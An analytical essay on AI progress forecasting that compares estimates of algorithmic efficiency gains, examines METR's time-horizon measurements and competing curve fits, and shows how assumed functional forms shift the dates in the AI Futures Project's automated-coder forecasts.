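Better algorithms raise b, which shifts the line without changing its slope k. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, the researchers estimated k within families of models that share the same data and training methods. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each, and their average slope was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

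The result is very sensitive to k. The three families separately give yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. When the researchers estimated k from all models together, they got a slope of 0.22 and a yearly factor of only 2.7. They consider that slope too high because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms.

An appendix discusses the possibility that better algorithms raise k, which would make the line steeper. For example, suppose the new line is 10% steeper than the old one and crosses it at 10²¹ FLOP. The new algorithm then saves nothing at 10²¹ FLOP, a factor of 2.5 at 10²⁵ and a factor of 4 at 10²⁷. Testing this would require measuring how much capability has risen at several fixed compute budgets of very different sizes. The researchers had too few frontier models at such different scales, so they left the test for future work.

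The slopes for the three families are 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The newest family has the flattest line, which is the opposite of what a rising k would produce. But the researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result and could not explain it, and a slope based on four models is weak evidence.

### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

Another method doesn't require assuming a shape for the curve. Researchers choose a narrow range of capability and record how the lowest training compute among models in that range falls over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this for ten overlapping ranges and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

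If algorithmic gains grow with compute, the compute needed to reach a capability should fall faster for capabilities that originally took more. These estimates show no such pattern. The yearly reduction was 5-fold and 3-fold in the two lowest ranges, 400-fold and 300-fold in the next two, and 2-fold in each of the two highest. The researchers considered the method quite unreliable, so this is only weak evidence against scale dependence.

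Estimating the rate of progress from a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that at that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, can also distort estimates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT model with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a large efficiency gain if the compute used to train BERT is left out, but DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without it.

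Catch-up rates have limited use in forecasting because they measure how quickly the requirements for a capability fall after somebody has reached it, whereas a forecaster needs the requirement for a capability that nobody has reached. The agreement between some published estimates is also misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but two are about training and the third is about the falling cost of running models, which the post attributes mostly to distillation.

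### How much of the progress is better data

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That rate implies a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Ho finds hard to explain by changes in the models' design. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain came from better training data. Regressions on past models can't test this claim, because they don't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

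Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained new models by combining publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They used budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

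Making both changes together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is about a third of the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate factors. The yearly rate is also much lower than the 2.7-fold estimated from past models. Patel and Han suggest that many gains appear only at larger scales or with longer texts. Their choice of recipes, text and benchmarks also affects the result.

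The split between data and recipes could change with scale. Like Mohri and colleagues, Patel and Han expect carefully filtered data to matter less at larger scales. Much of the work on recipes, by contrast, keeps very large training runs from breaking down. This may save little compute in a small experiment, but it lets developers train with amounts of compute that would otherwise be impractical. Most of the text collections also come from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so developers cannot improve them indefinitely by selecting text more carefully.

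### Progress relative to which algorithm?

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues find a yearly gain of 63% against LSTMs but none against dense transformers. Estimates also depend on the target performance level. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress*, they vary for image classifiers by around a factor of ten between easy targets and difficult ones, which early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach.

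A forecaster has to measure progress against the same algorithm that defines the training requirement. Suppose a task needs 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest training run, using today's transformers, and budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. The wait is then 4.9 years unless someone finds a better algorithm. Adding the 63% annual gain measured against LSTMs would wrongly shorten it to 3.6 years, because the requirement is already based on transformers.

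### What happens if compute stops growing

If training budgets stopped growing, the 63% would fall to zero, because it comes entirely from larger training runs. Constant speed-ups would still be possible, but they may have been small. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the scale-independent part of an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, which is a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, about 9% a year, efficiency would double every eight years instead of every eight months.

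This figure leaves out the gain from adopting a better architecture at a fixed compute budget, which can be large even if it would have been larger with more compute. Forethought includes this gain and, using the earlier version's figures, estimates total progress from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with budgets growing as they actually did and 155-fold with a constant budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second, where nearly all of the progress comes from the switch to transformers.

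The table shows how long it would take to reduce a training requirement 1,000-fold if each rate continued with no growth in compute.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Wait for a 1,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up with old capabilities, median | 10-fold | 3 years |
| Shift of the capability line | 6-fold | 4 years |
| Regression on 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 7 years |
| Doubling every 13 months, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 11 years |
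| New recipes and data, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 15 years |
| Scale-independent gains only | 1.09-fold | 80 years |

The rates in the first three rows come from periods when budgets were growing, so they are probably too high for this purpose. The rate in the last row is probably too low because it leaves out better data and new architectures. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute, which would be surprising if nearly all progress depended on scale.

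Forethought argues that scale dependence could either lower or raise expected progress at fixed compute. The argument for lowering it is that past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, so if the future resembles the past, progress will also be slower once budgets stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers would find it harder to discover improvements that only become visible in large runs.

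The argument for raising it is that the past may be a poor guide. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, researchers who hold budgets at 10²⁷ FLOP are searching among algorithms that were useless at 10¹⁸, and there may be far more of them. A freeze at 10³² FLOP could leave even more to discover. Forethought has no measurements of how many such algorithms exist, and relies partly on analogies, such as the greater gains from organizing 10,000 people well than ten. This argument justifies a wider range of forecasts, with more probability on very fast progress, but does not support any particular rate.

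The two arguments also affect proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit under the cap in a little over six years. If the compute needed halved every 13 months instead, this would take almost eleven years, making the cap more effective and a ban on algorithmic research less necessary. A policy that lets training budgets grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress would be less effective, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice.

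## Which curves fit the measured time horizons of frontier models

METR's record of time horizons is the longest series of measurements of leading AI systems on realistic work, and many forecasts of when AI will do month-long jobs extrapolate it. The record shows how the length of tasks these systems can do has grown over time. To turn it into a training requirement, a forecaster also has to assume how fast effective compute has grown.

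### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from three collections. SWAA contains 66 small software actions, most of which take a person seconds or minutes. HCAST has longer problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench has research engineering problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31.

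METR estimates how long each task takes by paying professionals with about five years of experience to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A task typically gets about four attempts. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. These professionals start with no background on the problem and would take longer than someone who already knew the code, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

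Each AI agent then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, regardless of how long the AI takes. α and β are fitted separately for each AI model. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α is 4.9 and β is 0.7, the horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or a little over two hours.

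An agent can reliably succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail on others of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve also has only two parameters, so its upper and lower parts cannot move independently. As METR (2026) notes, an AI model that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

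### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

METR's original paper of March 2025 reported that time horizons were doubling every seven months, with a possible speed-up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

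The table compares several measured horizons with both rates, starting from the 59 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

| AI model | Released | Measured 50% horizon | At a 7-month doubling | At a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 39 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 5.5 hours |
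| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | about 8 hours | about 50 hours |

The slower rate fits earlier years, and the faster one fits 2025 and early 2026 better. The last row falls between them. Taken alone, the first and last measurements since February 2025 imply a doubling about every 4.3 months. But METR changed its tasks between those measurements, and a 27-hour horizon on the harder set may represent more progress than it would have on the old one.

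Individual estimates at the top of the range are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she decided this forecast was much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January median, though it comes from different tasks.

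*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives the same rate. Growth therefore seems to have changed little during 2026, which fits a single increase in the growth rate around 2024 better than a curve that steepens continuously. However, ten months is a short period for such a test, and the two estimates rely on some of the same models.

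The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Developers had been using little compute for it and could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of the total. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

### The training requirement behind the trend

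Suppose the horizon H grows by a factor h each year and effective compute E grows by a factor g. After t years, H = H₀·hᵗ and E = E₀·gᵗ. Eliminating t gives the effective compute at which a task of length H came within reach:

R(H) = E₀·(H/H₀)^a, with a = log g / log h

If the time horizon doubles every T months and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the compute a task requires follows a power law in task length, with exponent a = (T/12)·log₂ g. At fivefold yearly growth, a seven-month doubling time gives an exponent of 1.35, so a tenfold longer task needs about 23 times as much compute. A 3.6-month doubling time gives an exponent of 0.70, so a tenfold longer task needs about 5 times as much.

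Fivefold is about the growth in physical training compute alone. A forecaster who also counts better algorithms gets larger exponents.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Example | Exponent at a 7-month doubling | Exponent at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Bio Anchors' supply trends | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 5-fold | Physical compute only | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 10-fold | Genewein and colleagues' rounded figure | 1.94 | 1.00 |
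| 15-fold | 5-fold compute, 3-fold algorithms | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| 50-fold | 5-fold compute, 10-fold algorithms | 3.29 | 1.69 |

The same horizon data are compatible with exponents from 0.4 to 3.3. The training requirement could plausibly be linear in task length, as Bio Anchors assumes for its feedback-based horizon.

These differences have no effect on the date if effective compute keeps growing at the assumed rate, because a larger g raises the requirement and the supply by the same factor. At a 3.6-month doubling, models reach a tenfold longer task one year later in every row. The rows give different dates if physical compute stops growing while algorithms keep improving at the old rate. The wait for a tenfold longer task is then about 2.5 years with threefold algorithmic progress and about 1.7 years with tenfold progress. If physical compute was the only source of growth, models never reach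 the task. These waits are too short if algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs, as the experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest.

The change in the doubling time also has more than one possible explanation. If the exponent stayed at 1.35, growth in effective compute must have risen from fivefold to about 23-fold a year. If effective compute kept growing fivefold a year, the exponent fell by half. That could mean that long tasks add less to the training requirement than short ones did, or that developers found a training method better suited to long tasks. The trend alone cannot distinguish between these explanations because, as in the records of past models, newer models also tend to use more compute.

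Training compute may not explain all of the growth in time horizons either. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more computation at run time. If half of the recent doublings came from longer reasoning, training alone would have doubled the horizon only every 7.2 months, and the exponent at fivefold growth would be 1.39 instead of 0.70.

Other curves for the horizon over time imply other forms of requirement, as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate.

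| Horizon over time | Training requirement as tasks get longer |
|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential |
| Exponential | Power law |
| Exponential of an exponential | Logarithmic |
| Hyperbolic, infinite at a fixed date | Levels off |
| Sigmoid, with a ceiling | Power law at first, then infinite at the ceiling |

METR fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. This is good evidence against a training requirement that grows exponentially with task length, over the lengths measured so far. The evidence against a requirement that levels off as tasks get longer is weaker now, because most of the faster growth in time horizons came after that test.

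Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the exponent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for times based on only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the exponent would too. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the exponent.

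If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to the others. The true horizon would then have grown faster than the published one, and the exponent would be lower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

Several months before METR's update, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. METR had dismissed the sigmoid because it saw no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. In their fit, growth peaked on June 6, 2025, and had since slowed. The sigmoid's mean squared error was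 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

This comparison favors the sigmoid in two ways. The sigmoid has three parameters, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing the error in minutes, whereas METR minimized the error in the logarithm of the horizon. The squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Predicting double GPT-4's 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-5's horizon by only 10% adds about 188. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

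Later models provide a better test of the simple sigmoid, and it fails. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 2.3 hours, so the ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly above that, at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling.

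Ge and colleagues' preferred model is harder to reject. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning ability, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. The measured horizon instead rose above that trend, and by November it was more than three times what the trend predicts.

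Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about products of sigmoids that start one after another. The product first grows exponentially. Its growth slows as each component passes its midpoint and stops after the last one. With a fixed set of components, the percentage growth rate can only fall, yet it rises in METR's estimates. The model can still explain this if developers added new components, and Ge and colleagues said that sustained exponential growth would require further breakthroughs. A forecaster who accepts their account has to predict when breakthroughs will arrive, which cannot be determined from the horizon data.

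### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that can only rise and has the same shape for every AI model. A second version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

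The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bend was tested by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide.

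If compute raises ability steadily on this scale of difficulty, no single power law describes how much compute a task requires. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.35, a 30-minute task should need about 40 times as much compute as a 2-minute task. But on the flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with task length, the 30-minute task would need only a little more compute than the 2-minute one.

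Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither fit uses release dates, so the formula does not create the trend. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. METR's published trend thus behaves like a trend in ability converted to hours at a constant rate, so the flat stretch does not explain the faster growth since 2024.

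The result matters more for extrapolation. METR's tasks in this dataset run up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should continue the straight line. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would go from 27 hours to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in 9.5 months. If difficulty rose twice as steeply beyond 27 hours, it would take 19 months. If the curve had another flat stretch there, it would take almost no time. Tasks this long are difficult to build, and until someone builds them, a good fit below 30 hours provides little evidence about which of these is right.

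### Whether the exponential belongs to the axis

A more basic objection is that the exponential trend may depend on measuring progress in hours. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen roughly in a straight line, or in two straight lines with the steeper one starting around 2024. Each additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, which is about what one would expect from the design of the suite. The tasks range from roughly one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, so if they are spread evenly across those doublings, each contains about 6% of the tasks. Steady gains in the score then appear as exponential growth in hours.

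The way people slow down on hard tasks may explain why the logarithm of time is related so simply to difficulty. Psychologists who study how long people take on test questions often find that the time grows exponentially with the gap between a question's difficulty and a person's ability. A mathematics student may need an afternoon for a problem that would take a beginner months of study, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time behaves like this on METR's tasks, an AI system that improves by equal steps in difficulty will show exponential growth in its horizon, because the time people need grows exponentially with each step.

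How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at maintenance tasks from METR's code. An AI system's horizon on such tasks would be about ten times shorter if METR timed its own engineers instead of contractors.

Treating capability as proportional to hours leads to odd conclusions. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By that measure, the 7-hour gain from one upgrade exceeds all the field's earlier progress.

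One argument for measuring capability in hours of work is that hours have a practical meaning that index points lack. Employers buy labor by the hour, and a system that can work alone on a two-day project is useful in ways that one limited to two-hour projects is not. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do month-long projects is already measuring capability in hours. But time horizons are only loosely linked to economic value. While horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers gave results ranging from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of about 20%, the latter with many caveats.

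The choice of axis changes only the name of the training-requirement curve, as it did with the Epoch Capabilities Index. With an exponent of 0.70, the requirement is a power law in hours and an exponential in the score, and it grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every six points. Forecasts beyond the measured range can still differ, because forecasters usually extend whichever curve looks simplest on the chosen axis. The objection therefore undermines statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" more than a forecast for a task of known length and type.

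### Different horizons for different work

The trend describes self-contained software tasks that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method, with less detailed data, to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

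Models seem to have especially long time horizons on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found horizons about 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks. A 20-fold increase takes 16 months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time and 30 months at a seven-month one.

Time horizons appear to be much shorter, however, on everyday work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research work with METR-style estimates for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly, so the ratios are less certain. But METR's own results are consistent with shorter horizons on such work.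 The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR graded the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

A constant ratio of 33 would delay a given horizon by 18 months if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, but it would not change the exponent. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolation, so the ratio may be rising, though four months of data is too little to establish this. If it is rising, messy work has a larger exponent as well as a larger coefficient. For example, at fivefold annual growth, a horizon on office research that doubled every seven months would imply an exponent of 1.35, compared with 0.70 for clean software tasks.

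In some domains, task length is a poor measure of difficulty. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. No curve relating training requirements to task length would predict much in these domains.

The horizon also depends on whether a model can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured OpenAI's model when it had to answer without doing so. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers could not measure it more precisely because the model came close to the top of their tests. Using data up to April 2026, their earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes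 by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra passed 7 minutes, and perhaps 30, within months.

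## How far the assumed form moves the dates in published forecasts

Forecasters or their critics have recomputed the dates in a few published forecasts after changing the assumed curve. Some of the largest shifts come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It succeeds the model behind AI 2027, the same group's scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The newer model's first milestone is an automated coder, a system that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company.

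### From time horizons to an automated coder

The model starts from METR's trend in 80% time horizons. In a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of its builders explained that it converts each release date into an amount of effective compute by simulating how effective compute would have grown without help from AI. The model then extends the resulting curve until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The effective compute at that point is the training requirement, and simulated growth in chips, staff and AI assistance determines when a company meets it.

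The shape of the extended curve depends on the "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute. The one after it takes d·τ, then d²·τ, and so on. If E₀ is today's effective compute, n doublings require R, where

log₁₀(R/E₀) = τ·(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = τ·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

At d = 1, every doubling of task length multiplies the required effective compute by the same factor, so the requirement is a power law in task length. If d is below 1, the factor shrinks with each doubling, and the requirement levels off τ/(1 − d) orders of magnitude above today's effective compute. If d is above 1, the requirement rises faster than any power law, and at d = 2 it is exponential in task length.

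Eli Lifland, one of the builders, chose medians of 0.92 for d and 5.5 months for the present doubling time. The table shows what these values imply for a system that starts with a 30-minute horizon, if effective compute grows at a steady rate. The builders disagreed about the horizon an automated coder needs, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median at 3 years of work and Lifland's at about 125 years.

| Growth factor d | Wait for a 3-year horizon | Wait for a 125-year horizon | Wait for an infinite horizon |
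|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.92 | 3.9 years | 4.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.00 | 6.2 years | 8.7 years | never |
| 1.05 | 8.6 years | 13.9 years | never |

Choosing a threshold of 125 years instead of 3 moves the forecast date by only eight months at d = 0.92, but by two and a half years on the exponential trend. The assumed form therefore also determines how much the choice of threshold matters.

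The full model behaves the same way. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa notes that the growth factor alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings, a pure exponential moves the date from 2029 to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months, which fits the trend since 2024, brings the date back to 2030 and so offsets most of the effect of the form.

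One of the builders ran a similar comparison in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Raising d to 0.99 moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder to January 2040. Raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead moved it to December 2039. Raising the required horizon, even to the highest value the website allows, could not delay it that long. When the automated coder arrives later, the progress that follows is also slower, because compute grows more slowly by then in the model. The time from an automated coder to superintelligence was 2.7 years at d = 0.90 and over four years at d = 1.

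### The case for cheaper doublings

The builders' main argument for a factor below 1 is that an exponential can't reach an infinite horizon at a finite amount of effective compute. METR measures task length in human time, so a system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to go to infinity at that amount.

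Lifland thought an infinite horizon was likely but not certain. One possible objection is that even a very good system will fail more often on longer tasks, so its success rate will eventually drop below 80%. Lifland considered this by imagining human coders sped up 100 times, who could try a task 100 times in the time an ordinary coder has for one attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1.6% chance of success, and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, they finish at least 80% of tasks of any length.

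He also argues that each doubling of task length should need less additional training as tasks get longer, because the skills required carry over more from one task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge that differs from task to task, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking down problems and noticing mistakes.

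Neither argument gives much evidence about tasks of hours or days. A horizon could follow a power law for many more doublings and turn upward only near the end. Lifland's intuition was that doublings become substantially easier somewhere between weeks and months. He concluded that the model's formula, which makes each doubling easier than the last from the start, was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple.

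A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a different objection, that the argument from infinite horizons describes how METR's measure responds to better systems. It doesn't show that systems will improve sooner or be able to replace coders at a lower level of compute. Someone who expected automated coders at a certain level of effective compute could learn that the horizon trend curves upward well before that level and still have no reason to change the estimate. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a system is an automated coder.

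His reply is convincing for a measured horizon, because a company hardly needs its coders if a system reliably finishes projects that take a person three years. It is less convincing for an extrapolated horizon, because the forecaster then has to know that the bend in the curve reflects a real ability to finish such projects.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The earlier AI 2027 model used a similar formula, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model in June 2025. The model gave about 40 to 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. This total doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a system that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder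 almost as soon as one that could do 15-minute tasks. Because the 10% figure had such a large effect on the date, titotal was surprised that the model gave it no uncertainty.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the system already is. This resolves the nanosecond example but provides no evidence for the 10% figure. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes, so on the same curve the first would take about 16 years rather than 4.5 months.

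titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three free parameters and each growing faster than an exponential. The difference in fit was negligible. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The authors agreed that many curves fit the past equally well and said they relied on their conceptual arguments more than on the recent speed-up. They also said that they should have given the superexponential curve more weight than 45%.

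Some of the other problems were mistakes in the code. When run backward, the model implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI. A faulty interpolation caused this, and fixing it delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

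Changing the horizon curve in the AI 2027 model from superexponential to exponential moves the date back 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. The newer model gives December 2031 for the same milestone, about five years after the January 2027 date. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of that difference to each of three changes: new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of the compute needed for experiments.

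The remaining two years come from the new model giving AI assistance a smaller effect before coding is fully automated, partly because the functional form changed. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the assistance lasted, an assumption the forecasters had not noticed they were making. In the new model, further gains become harder to find as efficiency rises.

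### Replacing the time horizon with uplift

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. These shifts came from revised parameter estimates rather than a new curve. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

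The AI Futures Project's next update, later in 2026, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Brendan, another forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

This update also changed the method. The authors wrote that disagreement over superexponential horizons can produce vastly different predictions, and that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for present uplift, five months for the doubling time, and 20 for the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from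 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The form matters less here because the extrapolation is shorter. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, the wait would fall from 21 months to 19. For the 3-year horizon in the table above, which is almost 14 doublings away, the same change would cut the wait by more than two years.

However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR experiment that probably underestimated the effect. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4. At a five-month doubling time, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the automated coder 44 months away, and an uplift of 4 puts it 13 months away. The new method therefore replaces much of the uncertainty about form with uncertainty about present uplift, which better experiments could reduce.

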